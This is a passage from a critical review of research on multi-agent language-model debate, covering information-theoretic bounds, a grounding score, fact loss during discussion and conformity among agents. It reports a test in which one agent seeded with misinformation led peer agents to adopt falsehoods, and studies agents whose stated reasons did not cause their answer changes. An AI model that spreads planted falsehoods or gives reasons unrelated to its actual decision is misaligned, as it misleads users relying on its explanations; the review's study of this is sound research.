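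Du and colleagues print two general templates, which contain only the other agents' answers and a request for an updated response. The debate is closed if a program sends such a prompt to the model with nothing before it, but not if the prompt continues a conversation that already includes the problem. To tell whether a debate is closed, one therefore has to know everything in the model's context, not just the wording of the follow-up prompt.

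Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, write the same procedure as a formula. In every round, each agent's reply depends on the other agents' replies from the previous round and on the query, which includes the instructions and the question. The formula meets Shin's requirement that agents see only the last round's replies, but not the requirement that evidence appear only once, at least where the passages are part of the query. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* does not meet the first requirement, because debaters in its model respond to all the messages from earlier rounds.

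An intermediate case is a fact-checking debate that repeats the claim in each round but not the passage. Agents might first answer "I cannot tell" and then recall the right verdict when they reread the claim. Across a benchmark, correctly remembered verdicts match the passages, so the agents' later outputs would contain more information about the passages even though the agents had not reread them.

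A weaker form of the inequality still holds here. If the claim is fixed and only the passage varies, the outputs cannot gain information, because both rounds use the same claim. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this conditional form to limit how much the last output in a chain of agents can reveal about each agent's private data.

Shin accepts that Theorem 1 does not cover a debate that repeats the evidence in every round, so the disagreement is about how common closed debates are. They could arise when a designer removes a long document after the first round to save space, or when one model reads the document and reports to others. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes a system of the second kind, in which smaller models take in the raw material and larger ones coordinate the work. If the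 larger models see only the smaller ones' reports, debate among them cannot restore a fact that those reports omitted.

The theorem does not apply when the debaters can still see the evidence, but this does not show that they use the evidence. Three agents with all three trial reports in front of them may still end by writing only "yes". Their outputs would fall from six bits to one as before, although no inequality required the drop.

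### Long chains of thought

Shin extends the theorem to single models that write long reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Shin writes that "more internal computation is more compression, not more grounding," arguing that each reasoning step is another link in a closed chain, so longer reasoning can only lose more of the evidence.

This treats a chain of thought as though each step depended only on the one before it. But each small piece of text a language model generates depends on everything still in its context, including the prompt and the reasoning so far. When the model generates its fiftieth step, the passage is still in context along with the forty-ninth step. The Markov condition depends on whether the evidence remains available, and it does, even though it arrives only once.

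Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the same inequality to a single model and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that passing messages loses information that a single long chain of reasoning preserves. Their argument concerns information about the correct answer, Y, whereas Shin's concerns information about the evidence. They let C be everything available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning, and M be the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass to one another. M is produced from C, so I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). The lowest achievable error rate with C is also no higher than with M, because someone with C could generate the messages and then decide as the multi-agent system would.

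The two arguments conflict only because they assume different things about the model's context. Tran and Kiela's single agent keeps its whole context, while Shin's model keeps only the last step. Shin's assumption would fit a system that periodically replaces its work with a summary and continues from the summary alone. It does not fit ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, however long the chain is.

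A weaker form of Shin's concern may still hold. Models use long contexts imperfectly and may overlook a relevant fact among thousands of words. Tran and Kiela represent this by supposing that the agent works from a degraded copy of C, in which some material is missing, altered or buried among distractions. Their inequality still guarantees that C contains at least as much information as the messages, but not that the degraded copy does. A well-organised group of agents could then do better than one agent that has lost track of its material. Similarly, a passage can remain in the context but have almost no influence on the five-thousandth word of reasoning. Whether this happens depends on the model and has to be tested by experiment.

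Tran and Kiela tested their prediction with three families of models on questions that require combining several facts. They gave single agents and groups the same total allowance of reasoning text. A single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every allowance except the smallest, which was too short for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct and a debate 38.0%. These results fit the view that exchanging messages adds little when reasoning text is limited, but they measure only whether answers were correct, not how much of the evidence survived in the agents' reasoning.

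*PACE* (2026), which compares the benefits of extra agents, samples and reasoning, states that Tran and Kiela's bound applies only when the total amount of reasoning text is fixed and the single agent does not get worse as its context grows. Groups of agents can avoid the limit when the material is divided among them, or when they can use external tools or run code. The same exceptions matter for Shin's theorem, because a debate is no longer closed once an agent looks something up and brings in information that the first round did not contain.

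### Keeping the record and reading the evidence again

Shin's remedy is to let agents return to the evidence. Theorem 2 supposes that each round keeps the previous output and attaches something new to it, so that Oᵗ⁺¹ = (Oᵗ, Aᵗ⁺¹), where an agent produces the addition Aᵗ⁺¹ with direct access to E. It then states that

I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≥ I(E;Oᵗ)

The difference between the two sides is I(E;Aᵗ⁺¹|Oᵗ), the information about the evidence that the addition provides beyond the earlier output. This cannot be negative, since a reader who gains nothing from the addition can ignore it. Shin calls the result a "sub-martingale", a term for a random quantity whose expected next value is at least its present one. As with Theorem 1, the quantity is not random, so the result is only that it never falls.

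The proof of this inequality doesn't use the agents' access to the evidence. Keeping the old output preserves its information, whether the addition is a peer's opinion or a string of random letters. Any debate that preserves its transcript therefore satisfies the inequality, including the debates that Theorem 1 is meant to show are flawed. Agents need access to the evidence only to increase the information. If they read the whole transcript but never see the passages again, the transcript carries exactly as much information about the passages as the first round did, however many rounds they add.

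In the six-bit example, the full lists of results and sizes remain in the transcript after the agents have reduced their replies to "yes". An auditor can still read them there. An agent can too if its next prompt includes the early rounds, and it can then restore the details in its own reply. The latest outputs may therefore go from six bits to one and back to six, which would be impossible if each round depended only on the one before. Shin's discussion describes debaters as reading shared transcripts. If those transcripts include all the earlier rounds, the third condition of Theorem 1 is false for those debates.

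If agents reread the evidence without keeping earlier output, their new output may be better or worse. An agent may use the passage to fill in something a peer omitted, or it may discard a careful analysis and write one word. The cases compare as follows, where "latest outputs" means everything the agents write in the most recent round.

| What agents read in each later round | What follows about information on the evidence |
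|---|---|
| Only the previous round's outputs | The latest outputs carry no more than the previous round's |
| The previous round's outputs and the question | The same, but only with the question held fixed |
| All earlier outputs, without question or evidence | The latest outputs carry no more than the first round's; the full transcript carries exactly what the first round did |
| The previous round's outputs and the evidence | The latest outputs may carry more or less than before |
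| All earlier outputs and the evidence | The full transcript never loses information and may gain some; the latest outputs may carry more or less |

Shin applies Theorem 2 to the preprint's own procedure, Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning. One model writes an initial analysis, another asks questions about its weak points, and a checker answers them by consulting the evidence again. Shin argues that each round's output contains the previous one, so information can only accumulate. But by Shin's description, the procedure also removes or qualifies claims that the checker finds unsupported, and it updates its verdict. After a deletion or a changed verdict, the output no longer contains all of the previous one.

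This could matter when a sentence is partly right. Suppose the analysis states that the first trial was large and found shorter stays, but the trial found longer ones. If the checker deletes the whole sentence, the true fact about the trial's size is lost too. Theorem 2 covers a log that keeps every version of the analysis, and it covers the final analysis only if nothing was removed along the way. Removing false claims is a sensible way to improve grounding, and the procedure might do so, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

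### More information does not mean better reasons

Both theorems are about how many bits outputs carry, which matters here only if more bits mean more faithful reasoning. No reasoning can score higher on Shin's definition than a word-for-word copy of the passage, since the copy already carries all the information in the passage.

Mutual information does not measure causal faithfulness or validity. If agent B in the original veradine example had pasted the whole passage under its answer, it would have earned the maximum score, even though the answer would still have come from memory. An agent could also copy out all three trial reports, two of which found longer stays, and conclude that most of the trials found shorter ones. Its output would carry all six bits even though its conclusion contradicted the reports.

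Mutual information is also only a loose measure of grounding. Suppose an agent reverses every result, writing "longer" wherever a passage reports "shorter" and vice versa. Every result it states is false, but its output still carries full information about the evidence, because a reader who knows about the reversal can reconstruct the evidence perfectly.

A fall in information can also be harmless, as the six-bit example shows. Between the first and second rounds, the agents drop the sizes of the trials, which were not part of the question. Their reasoning loses three bits but remains as well grounded and valid as before. Between the second and third rounds, they drop the results, which were their reasons. This omission is more serious, but it removes only two more bits.

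The measure has a broader problem when applied to reasoning. Drawing a conclusion from evidence is a form of processing, and processing can never add information about what one started with. If an agent lists how long each of 412 patients stayed in hospital, a reader can work out the average from the list. If another agent calculates the average and reports only that, the information falls, although most readers would find the second output more useful. The inequality compares what perfect readers with unlimited computing power could extract, but actual debaters and judges are imperfect and have limited computing power.

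Real models can do better with less to read when the text removed is misleading. In Tian and colleagues' method, for example, agents evaluate the previous round's replies before each new round and delete those they judge to be wrong. Deleting replies cannot add information to those that remain, but the method generally gave more accurate answers than ordinary debate on tests of mathematics and language understanding.

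Shin's grounding metric, the Supported Faithfulness Score, differs from mutual information in the same way. The score averages the support that the evidence gives to each claim in a response. Suppose a response makes two claims, one with a support of 0.8 and one with none, for a score of 0.4. If the agent omits the unsupported claim in the next round because no peer repeated it, the score doubles to 0.8, although no agent has reread the evidence. The data processing inequality does not rule out this increase. Shin notes that the inequality extends to a family of statistical measures of dependence between evidence and outputs, but an average of support scores is not one of them.

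The preprint is inconsistent about whether Theorem 1 applies to the score. Shin first describes the score's value in each round as what the theorem bounds, but writes when presenting the results that the score is not a direct estimator of mutual information, and that estimating mutual information for language models remains an open problem. The later statement is correct. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* likewise describes mutual information between high-dimensional quantities, such as long texts, as "notoriously hard" to estimate. A decline in the score over several rounds would show that the debaters' claims had become less well supported on average. It would not confirm the theorem, nor would a rise, such as the small one in the last round of Shin's own five-round debates, refute it.

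Shin nevertheless calls the theorem falsifiable, and ends by conjecturing that any reasoning procedure with the same Markov structure obeys the same bound. The bound follows mathematically from that structure, so no experiment could overturn it. If someone did measure a real rise in information, it would mean that the procedure was not closed. Experiments can test how much of the evidence debaters leave out when nothing forces them to, and whether the remaining claims have any support in that evidence.

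## Experiments that check debaters' reasons against the evidence

Two experiments from 2026 measure what happens to evidence in a debate. Shin measured how much of what debaters wrote is supported by the supplied passages. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, counted how many of the supplied facts the agents still mentioned after three rounds. High support doesn't guarantee high retention, or the reverse. If an agent copies only one sentence from a ten-sentence passage, the passage supports everything the agent wrote, but the agent has retained only a tenth of the passage. If the agent copies the whole passage and adds ten invented sentences, it has retained everything, but the passage supports only half of what it wrote.

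### How the Supported Faithfulness Score works

The Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) measures, from 0 to 1, how well a set of passages supports a response. A language model, GPT-4o in the main results, splits the response into claims that each assert one thing, so "X because Y" becomes two claims, and leaves out remarks about method or style. For every pair of claim and passage, a program calculates a similarity, which is close to 1 when the two texts mean nearly the same. It also uses a model trained to recognise entailment, which classifies whether the claim follows from the passage (1 for yes, 0 for no). The product of these two numbers is the passage's support for the claim. The program takes the highest support each claim gets from any one passage and averages these values over all the claims to get the score.

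Suppose an agent in the invented veradine trial writes: "The trial enrolled 412 adults with pneumonia. Patients on veradine stayed in hospital for a median of nine days, and patients on placebo stayed longer. Regulators later withdrew the drug." The calculation below uses made-up similarities.

| Claim | Similarity | Follows from the passage? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults with pneumonia | 0.75 | Yes (1) | 0.75 |
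| Patients on veradine stayed a median of nine days | 0.85 | Yes (1) | 0.85 |
| Patients on placebo stayed longer | 0.80 | No (0) | 0 |
| Regulators withdrew veradine | 0.45 | No (0) | 0 |

The response scores (0.75 + 0.85 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.40. The statement about placebo is false but closely resembles the passage, so it would have scored well on similarity alone. The statement about regulators is true in the example, but the passage doesn't contain it.

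The score depends on how closely the supported claims match the evidence as well as how many are supported, so it isn't the percentage of supported claims. If the passage had supported all four claims at a similarity of 0.8, the response would have scored 0.8, and only a response that nearly quoted the passage would score 1. Single answers in Shin's experiment averaged roughly 0.35, which would mean that the evidence supported about half of their claims if the supported ones had a typical similarity of 0.7.

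Combining evidence also earns no credit, because each claim has to follow from a single passage. In the earlier example with three trial reports, "most of the trials found longer stays" could follow from the three reports together but from none of them alone, so it would score zero. A debater who lists the three results would outscore one who lists them and then draws the right conclusion. This matters for debates, where agents should ideally combine what they have read.

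Shin reports that the ranking of procedures stays the same when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of GPT-4o, splits the responses into claims. This check used 150 responses from three procedures. Three procedures can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match is weak evidence, and the two models' lists of claims for individual responses overlapped by only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more convincing check varied the confidence threshold for a yes from the entailment model. Moving it between 0.3 and 0.9 kept the ranking the same and changed the scores by at most 0.05.

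### Sixteen procedures compared

Shin ran 16 procedures on 300 claims from SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with biomedical abstracts, and 1,000 claims from FEVER, a similar benchmark based on Wikipedia. Shin used GPT-4o for all 16 procedures and repeated five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and their makers have long since replaced them, so the scores come from much weaker debaters than those available now.

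These are ten of the SciFact results with GPT-4o. SocraSynth is an existing debate framework that Shin ran for five rounds. DebateCV is what Shin calls a "conformity-vote" debate. EGSR (Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning) is Shin's own evidence-checking procedure.

| Procedure | Accuracy | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| Single answer with retrieved passages | 0.481 | 0.301 |
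| Single agent, Socratic prompt | 0.541 | 0.221 |
| Socratic self-questioning without outside evidence | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Self-refinement (SSR) | 0.211 | 0.333 |
| SocraSynth debate | 0.481 | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieved passages | 0.494 | 0.204 |
| DebateCV | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| Majority-vote debate | 0.536 | 0.006 |
| EGSR | 0.482 | 0.343 |

DebateCV is Shin's main example of the Debate Trap, because it "preserves" 88% of the single answer's accuracy while losing 43% of its score. In absolute terms accuracy fell by seven percentage points, which many people would not call preserved. With 300 claims, the fall is also hard to pin down. If we treat the two procedures as separate samples, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of 15. (Both procedures answered the same claims, so a paired comparison would probably be tighter.)

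SocraSynth and EGSR are a clearer example. Their accuracies are almost identical, at 0.481 and 0.482, but their SFS scores are 0.213 and 0.343. The self-refinement method is more extreme, since it gets almost four claims in five wrong and is still nearly as accurate as the single answer. Across all 16 procedures, the correlation between accuracy and SFS is about −0.1, so accuracy is almost no help in predicting how well the evidence supports a procedure's reasons.

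That result gives only averages for whole procedures, so it can't show whether the weak form of the inference holds, which is that the reasons have more support in debates where the agents agree on the right answer than in debates generally. The single answers' average of 0.349, for example, could come from 0.50 when the answer was right and 0.13 when it was wrong, or from nearly equal averages in both cases. Someone could make this comparison from the raw outputs, which Shin lists as public, but the preprint does not report it.

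Shin found that when two procedures reached the same verdict on a claim, their scores differed by more than 0.05 in 70% of cases, so the verdict doesn't determine the score. But 0.05 is a low threshold, because one extra supported claim can raise the score of a four-claim response by 0.20. Some differences would appear even if the same procedure ran twice, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 70% comes from the procedures. The shared verdict may also be wrong, so the figure isn't specific to correct answers.

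### Is debate what lowers the score?

The most dramatic number in the table is the least informative, because the majority-vote debate outputs only a verdict of about 30 characters, which leaves almost nothing to score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.011 on the same procedure and the 0.0004 on FEVER are low for the same reason.

SocraSynth, DebateCV and the debate with retrieval do produce text to score, and all three score between 0.20 and 0.22. A single agent with a Socratic prompt scored about the same, at 0.221, a fall of 37% from the plain answer, compared with 39% for SocraSynth. That agent had no peers to please, so something other than social pressure lowered its score, and the same cause may also have lowered the debates' scores.

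Debate with retrieval scored slightly below SocraSynth, though Shin's account suggests that debaters drift because they lose touch with the evidence, and so giving them passages should raise the score. Retrieval also lowered the single answer's score, from 0.349 to 0.301, and its accuracy by almost 11 points. The passages may help debaters only if they see them again in every round, but that would not explain why the single answer got worse.

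The scores for individual rounds are the strongest evidence against blaming the exchange of arguments for the low scores. In SocraSynth, GPT-4o scored 0.156 in round one, 0.132 in round two, 0.125 in round four and 0.131 in round five. Shin attributes the drop after round one to the first exchange of arguments, so the round-one texts must have been written before it. Those texts already scored less than half as much as the single answer. Of the 0.224 gap between the single answer and round four, 0.193 (86%) was there before any debater had read another's argument.

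The comparison is rough, because all these round scores are below the 0.213 that Shin gives for SocraSynth as a whole, and the preprint doesn't explain the mismatch. Still, the scores fell only 20% across the rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fell by a similar amount, from 0.172 in round one to 0.133 in round three. Scores do fall during the debate, as Shin predicts, but by much less than the headline figures.

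The instruction to argue is a more likely source of the early gap. A model that has to make a case will add background, anticipate objections and assert things for effect, and the passage supports little of that. If a format also assigns opposite sides, one debater must defend the wrong verdict, which the evidence can't fully support. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since response length on FEVER had almost no correlation with score (−0.02). One could separate the effect of arguing from that of debating by asking a single model to argue a side and scoring what it writes.

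Some of the fall does look like a real loss of evidence. Shin also measured the share of the supplied evidence that each response cites, which adding material doesn't lower. That share was 62% for the single answer and 50% for SocraSynth.

On FEVER, even the basic difference between debating and answering alone nearly disappears. SocraSynth scored an average of 0.091 standard deviations below the single answer, compared with 1.12 below on SciFact. If the scores followed a bell curve, which they don't quite, a debate's response would score below a single answer about 53% of the time on FEVER and 79% on SciFact. The FEVER difference is still statistically significant (p = 0.0003) because the sample is large.

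This fits poorly with Shin's proposal that debaters recall the verdict and peer pressure changes only the justification. Models know Wikipedia facts far better than specialised biomedical findings, so recall should be most common on FEVER, and the justifications there should have drifted the most. Scores on FEVER were lower and so had less room to fall, but the result is still the opposite of what we would expect.

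Several figures in the preprint also conflict:

- Shin groups a procedure called "unilateral debate" with the majority vote as scoring about zero, but the main table gives it 0.207.
- The 95% interval for the majority vote's fall runs from −0.222 to −0.193, which excludes the actual fall of 0.343. Its midpoint matches the gap between the majority vote and SocraSynth, so it may belong to that comparison.
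- The two models' rankings of the procedures supposedly have a rank correlation of 0.94. For five procedures without ties, a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 0.1.
- On FEVER, only 13,630 of the 16,000 runs succeeded. If the failures were concentrated in a few procedures, they could have shifted the comparisons.

The observation that procedures with the same accuracy can have very different scores still holds. But the experiment needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on the exact size of the differences.

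### Checking the reasons during the process

In the version of EGSR that Shin describes for the experiments, each iteration addresses one question about the analysis, such as what evidence supports an assumption or whether there is a counterexample. The procedure retrieves five passages and generates an answer from these alone, without access to the original claim or the earlier reasoning, so that the answer isn't simply a defense of them. It then updates the verdict. It stops after three iterations, or earlier if two of three conditions hold: the evidence seems sufficient, the verdict is stable, and one verdict has clearly higher confidence than the others.

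With GPT-4o, EGSR scored 0.343 on SFS, which Shin describes as recovering 98% of the baseline, the model's score when it is asked once with no debate. EGSR therefore takes several more steps than a single answer to reach nearly the same level of support, and its accuracy is almost 11 points lower. It scores higher on SFS than the debates do, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it to a single answer.

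Its score also partly reflects the similarity between its checker and the metric. In Shin's pseudocode, the checker uses an entailment model to test answers against the evidence, and SFS uses one to test claims against the evidence. A procedure that filters its output with one test will tend to do well on a similar test. Human readers, or a different kind of metric, would have to confirm the gain.

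Shin treats the comparison with Socratic self-questioning, which scored 0.308, as direct support for the theorem about closed debates, because EGSR returns to outside evidence and self-questioning doesn't. But the two procedures also differ in how they divide up the work and which passages they use, so any of these differences could explain the 0.035 gap. The reported effect size of 0.71 is also hard to believe. With a gap of 0.035, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, but one supported claim can change a response's score by several times that amount.

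The experiment also doesn't really test whether evidence accumulates over rounds, because 90% of EGSR runs stopped after one iteration. On FEVER, Shin kept costs down by having the model generate its own evidence instead of consulting outside sources, and so does not count the result as a replication.

In EGSR's favour, its average confidence of 0.536 was close to its accuracy of 0.482, while the majority-vote debate had a confidence of 0.859 and an accuracy of 0.536. If the procedures measured confidence in comparable ways, checking the evidence made the model much less overconfident. When Shin added adversarial passages, EGSR's score fell only slightly, from 0.343 to 0.324.

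*Tool-MAD* (2026) builds a similar check into a fact-checking system whose agents retrieve evidence as they debate. In every round, a program scores each response by the share of its statements that the retrieved evidence supports. The debate continues if that share is below 0.7 or if the response does not address the question well enough. For example, a response with three supported statements out of five would score 0.6, so the round would count as inconclusive.

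A rule like this stops debaters from finishing with a right answer and no support. But it can't show that debate produces grounded reasons, because the system discards the rounds that would count against that claim. The threshold was also chosen to fit the scores, since many responses fell between 0.7 and 0.8 and a stricter limit would have rejected too many that looked reasonable. A response can therefore pass with three in ten of its statements unsupported, and one of those may be the actual reason for the verdict.

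### How many facts survive a discussion

Wan and colleagues measured the loss of evidence more directly by giving agents known facts and tracking those facts. Their 710 ethics cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and their 1,044 news cases come from articles on disputed public issues. GPT-5 broke each background text into short facts, an average of 12 per ethics case and 16 per news case, and marked about eight of them as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone judges the issue.

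Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. It then wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts. In each of three rounds, it read other agents' posts and rewrote its own view in one paragraph, with instructions to keep its known facts as far as possible. GPT-5 listed the facts in each post. System-level retention is the share of the original facts that at least one agent still mentions.

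The ranges below cover three arrangements, in which agents read everyone's posts or only those of their neighbours in a tree or a chain.

| Model | News, critical facts after round 1 | News, after round 3 | Ethics, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.35–0.47 |
| Gemini 3 (Flash) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Flash) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.77–0.78 |

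Before the discussion, the agents retained almost all the critical facts. The abstract's figure of up to 72% of these facts lost in discussion comes from GPT-4.1 on the news cases. Qwen 3.5 lost less than 30% of them. The choice of model clearly matters more than which agents read which other agents' messages.

After the opening posts, agents never see their list of facts again. Their prompts contain the question, their own last post and the other agents' posts. Apart from the repeated question, these are closed debates. The data processing bound does not require any loss in such debates, so the agents' loss of between a fifth and three quarters of the critical facts reflects how these models write.

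Wan and colleagues also report retention for each agent, which looks much worse, at 0.12 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1 on the news cases. This measure is misleading because it divides the facts an agent kept by all the facts it started with or now mentions, so learning new facts lowers the score. An agent that began with four facts, kept them all and learned four more from its peers would score 4/8 = 0.5.

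### Why the facts disappear

Agents lose some facts just by rewriting their posts. Wan and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On the news cases, retention of critical facts fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in the full discussion, so interaction accounts for most of the loss.

But interaction pressures agents both to agree and to fit more material into the same paragraph. Agents in the control had to keep only their own four or so critical facts, while those in the discussion also had to respond to what several others had written. If a lone agent had to condense all the posts into one paragraph, we could see how much of the loss comes from lack of space.

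There are signs that much of the loss of facts in discussion comes from summarising. GPT-4.1 lost the most facts, and it also wrote the shortest descriptions when models were asked to describe 100 news articles briefly, averaging 87 words against 133 for Qwen 3.5 and 146 for Gemini 3. When a prompt told agents to be stubborn, they kept more of their disagreements but their retention of facts hardly changed, which counts against conformity as the main cause. The facts that survived were somewhat more general than those that were lost, at 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale of abstraction, as one would expect from summarising.

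Mixing models helped less than Wan and colleagues suggest. They conclude that diversity can slow the loss of critical facts, because groups made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of those facts in the news cases, while a mixture of three OpenAI models kept 36%. But in the main experiment, where every agent read every other agent's posts, groups using only one of these three models kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%. The mixed groups did about as well as that average and worse than groups using only Qwen 3.5. Their advantage over the OpenAI mixture may simply come from including two models that write longer posts.

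### When missing facts matter

Even good summaries omit facts, so losing facts is a problem only if they would have changed something. Wan and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether a reader given only the facts that at least one agent still mentioned would be seriously misled about the issue. The share of cases judged misleading was about a third after round one, and rose to 65% for ethics and 58% for news by round three. For the facts that all agents mentioned, the share was around 90% or more, but it was already that high after round one, when the agents had only begun to share what they knew.

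These percentages depend on how GPT-5 classifies what is misleading. Its prompt included the complete list of facts next to the shortened one, which draws attention to every omission. The labels for critical facts are uncertain too. When human annotators had to pick the critical fact out of two, they matched GPT-5's label 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wan and colleagues also tested where the final verdict comes from. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement, the majority's final answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. They interpret this as groups falling back on the model's prior leanings, but the direct question included the complete background description. The model was therefore judging with all the evidence, and a group that pooled its facts perfectly would match that judgement too. Measuring the model's prior would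 require asking the question without the background.

Wan and colleagues deliberately chose issues that divide people, so most of these cases have no correct answer, and the results don't directly bear on whether debaters converge on the right one. An exception is a follow-up on 100 ethics cases where human judges were nearly unanimous and a single model with the full background agreed with them. After discussion, the majority was wrong in 19.2% of these cases.

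Wan and colleagues attribute those errors to lost facts. The experiment can't establish this, because it may have assigned some agents the wrong answer at the start, and even a single model might get some of the cases wrong on a second attempt. The other 81% of cases are more relevant to whether agents' reasons are faithful. If the agents in those cases lost as many facts as in the main experiment, they agreed on the right answer even though their stated reasons no longer included most of the evidence. The paper doesn't report how many facts agents retained in these cases, so we can't tell how often this happened.

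Even then, a fact that no agent mentions may have influenced an answer. An agent can base its answer on a detail in a peer's post and leave that detail out of its own paragraph. Retention misses this because it measures only what agents write. In the next round, however, the detail no longer appears in any prompt, so an agent could recover it only by recalling the story from training or by guessing.

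Agents can also adopt claims that have no basis in the evidence. In another test on the news cases, one GPT-4.1 agent received misinformation instead of facts, while the others received facts. The misinformation appeared in 59% of the system's final outputs, and 37% of the normal agents included it in their conclusions. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it could read the full article. Wan and colleagues add that this malicious agent lowered the retention of critical facts from 46.5% to 19.3%, but 46.5% is their result for the ethics cases. The news figure is 32.2%, so the fall was about half as large as they report.

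### Scoring the reasons separately from the answer

Few studies score debaters' reasons. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that studies that analyse arguments do not measure whether later turns add anything new.

In the study by Keramati and colleagues, a language model scores the reasons. It is given the debater's instructions, the material the debater received and the debater's response, and must ignore whether the answer is right. It rates the response from 1 to 3 on several dimensions. For justification, a 3 requires several claims, each leading from evidence to an implication, while a 2 requires at least one supported claim and understandable reasoning. This scale can give credit to a sound argument that draws on several passages, which SFS would miss. But the scale is coarse, so a response with one supported claim and a response with four supported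 claims out of six could both get a 2, although the difference between them is larger than most of the differences in Shin's table.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the agents' task is to judge grounding, that is, whether a claim follows from the evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, a much newer model than Shin's, play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They read the same claim and evidence and debate for two rounds, then a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The panel improves on a single agent in some cases but not in others.

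Success at this task is still a form of accuracy. The panel judges whether a passage supports someone else's claim, and even when it judges correctly, its members' own explanations may contain things that the passage does not, as agent B's did in the veradine example.

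## Experiments on how debaters come to agree

Agent C in the veradine example followed its peers' votes and then borrowed A's reason. To find out whether real debaters do this, researchers have to examine what makes agents change their answers, usually by varying what they read between rounds.

### Persuasion, conformity and second thoughts

When an agent moves to a peer's answer, there are at least four possible explanations:

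- Persuasion: something in the peer's argument changed its answer.
- Conformity: it followed its peers because they held that answer, whatever their arguments.
- Recognition: seeing the answer led it to check that answer and find a reason of its own.
- Instability: it would have changed its answer anyway if asked again.

Conformity is the main worry for causal faithfulness, because a conforming agent may give an argument that played no part in its switch. A switch towards the majority is evidence only about what caused the answer, so the stated reasons may still be true.

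The simplest measure counts flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These counts depend on how many answers were right at the start. Suppose 80 of 100 answers start out right, and during a debate agents abandon four of those and correct three of the 20 wrong ones. Right-to-wrong flips are more common, and accuracy falls by one percentage point. Yet agents are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer (15%) as to abandon a right one (5%).

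Another measure is how often agents give the most common answer among their peers. This can exaggerate conformity, because it also counts agents that held the majority answer from the start. Neither measure can separate peer influence from instability in the agents' own answers without a control in which agents revise their answers alone.

### How many answers change without any peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, built their experiment around this control. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time: with no peer information, with its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning.

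| What the agent saw | Agents that changed answer | Accuracy of individual agents | Majority accuracy, all 4,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

In the control, more than a third of the agents changed their answer without any peers, so the 51% that changed after reading their peers' reasoning can't all be credited to the debate. On the same benchmark, the control rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a rate measured on one model can't serve as the control for another.

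Hao and colleagues classify a change as "strict conformity" if the agent kept its answer when revising alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. Of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when revising alone, 960 (29.3%) showed strict conformity. These agents had not seen their peers' arguments, so those arguments can't have persuaded them.

The 29.3% probably still includes some instability, because each agent had only one chance to change its answer alone. An agent that ignored its peers and picked between two answers at random would keep its answer in the control half the time, and in half of those cases it would switch in the other condition. If a peer happened to hold the other answer, the agent would count as a conformist. The problem is likely to be worse for questions on which copies of one model already disagree. In the data, 1,094 agents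 changed their answer only when they saw their peers' answers, but 581 changed only when alone. Running each condition several times would show how much of the 29.3% is due to chance.

### Whether right answers attract more agents than wrong ones

In the strict-conformity group, agents flipped from wrong to right 349 times, from right to wrong 295 times and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. The first two counts are close, but about half of the agents that started wrong had no peer with the right answer to copy. After adjusting for this and for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents adopted a peer's right answer 33% of the time and abandoned their own right answer for a peer's wrong one 24% of the time.

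This result is encouraging for debate, and it bears on the dispute between Choi's neutral model and Hu's theory about whether right replies have more influence than wrong ones. But right replies had this advantage even when agents saw none of their peers' reasoning. Adding the reasoning made agents more likely to follow their peers, raising the rates to 40% for right peers and 32% for wrong ones. Both rates rose by about the same amount, so the gap stayed between eight and nine percentage points. Recognition could explain this pattern, since an agent may find a right answer easier to justify once it has seen it. The intervals around both gaps are wide, at roughly four to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the quality of the arguments.

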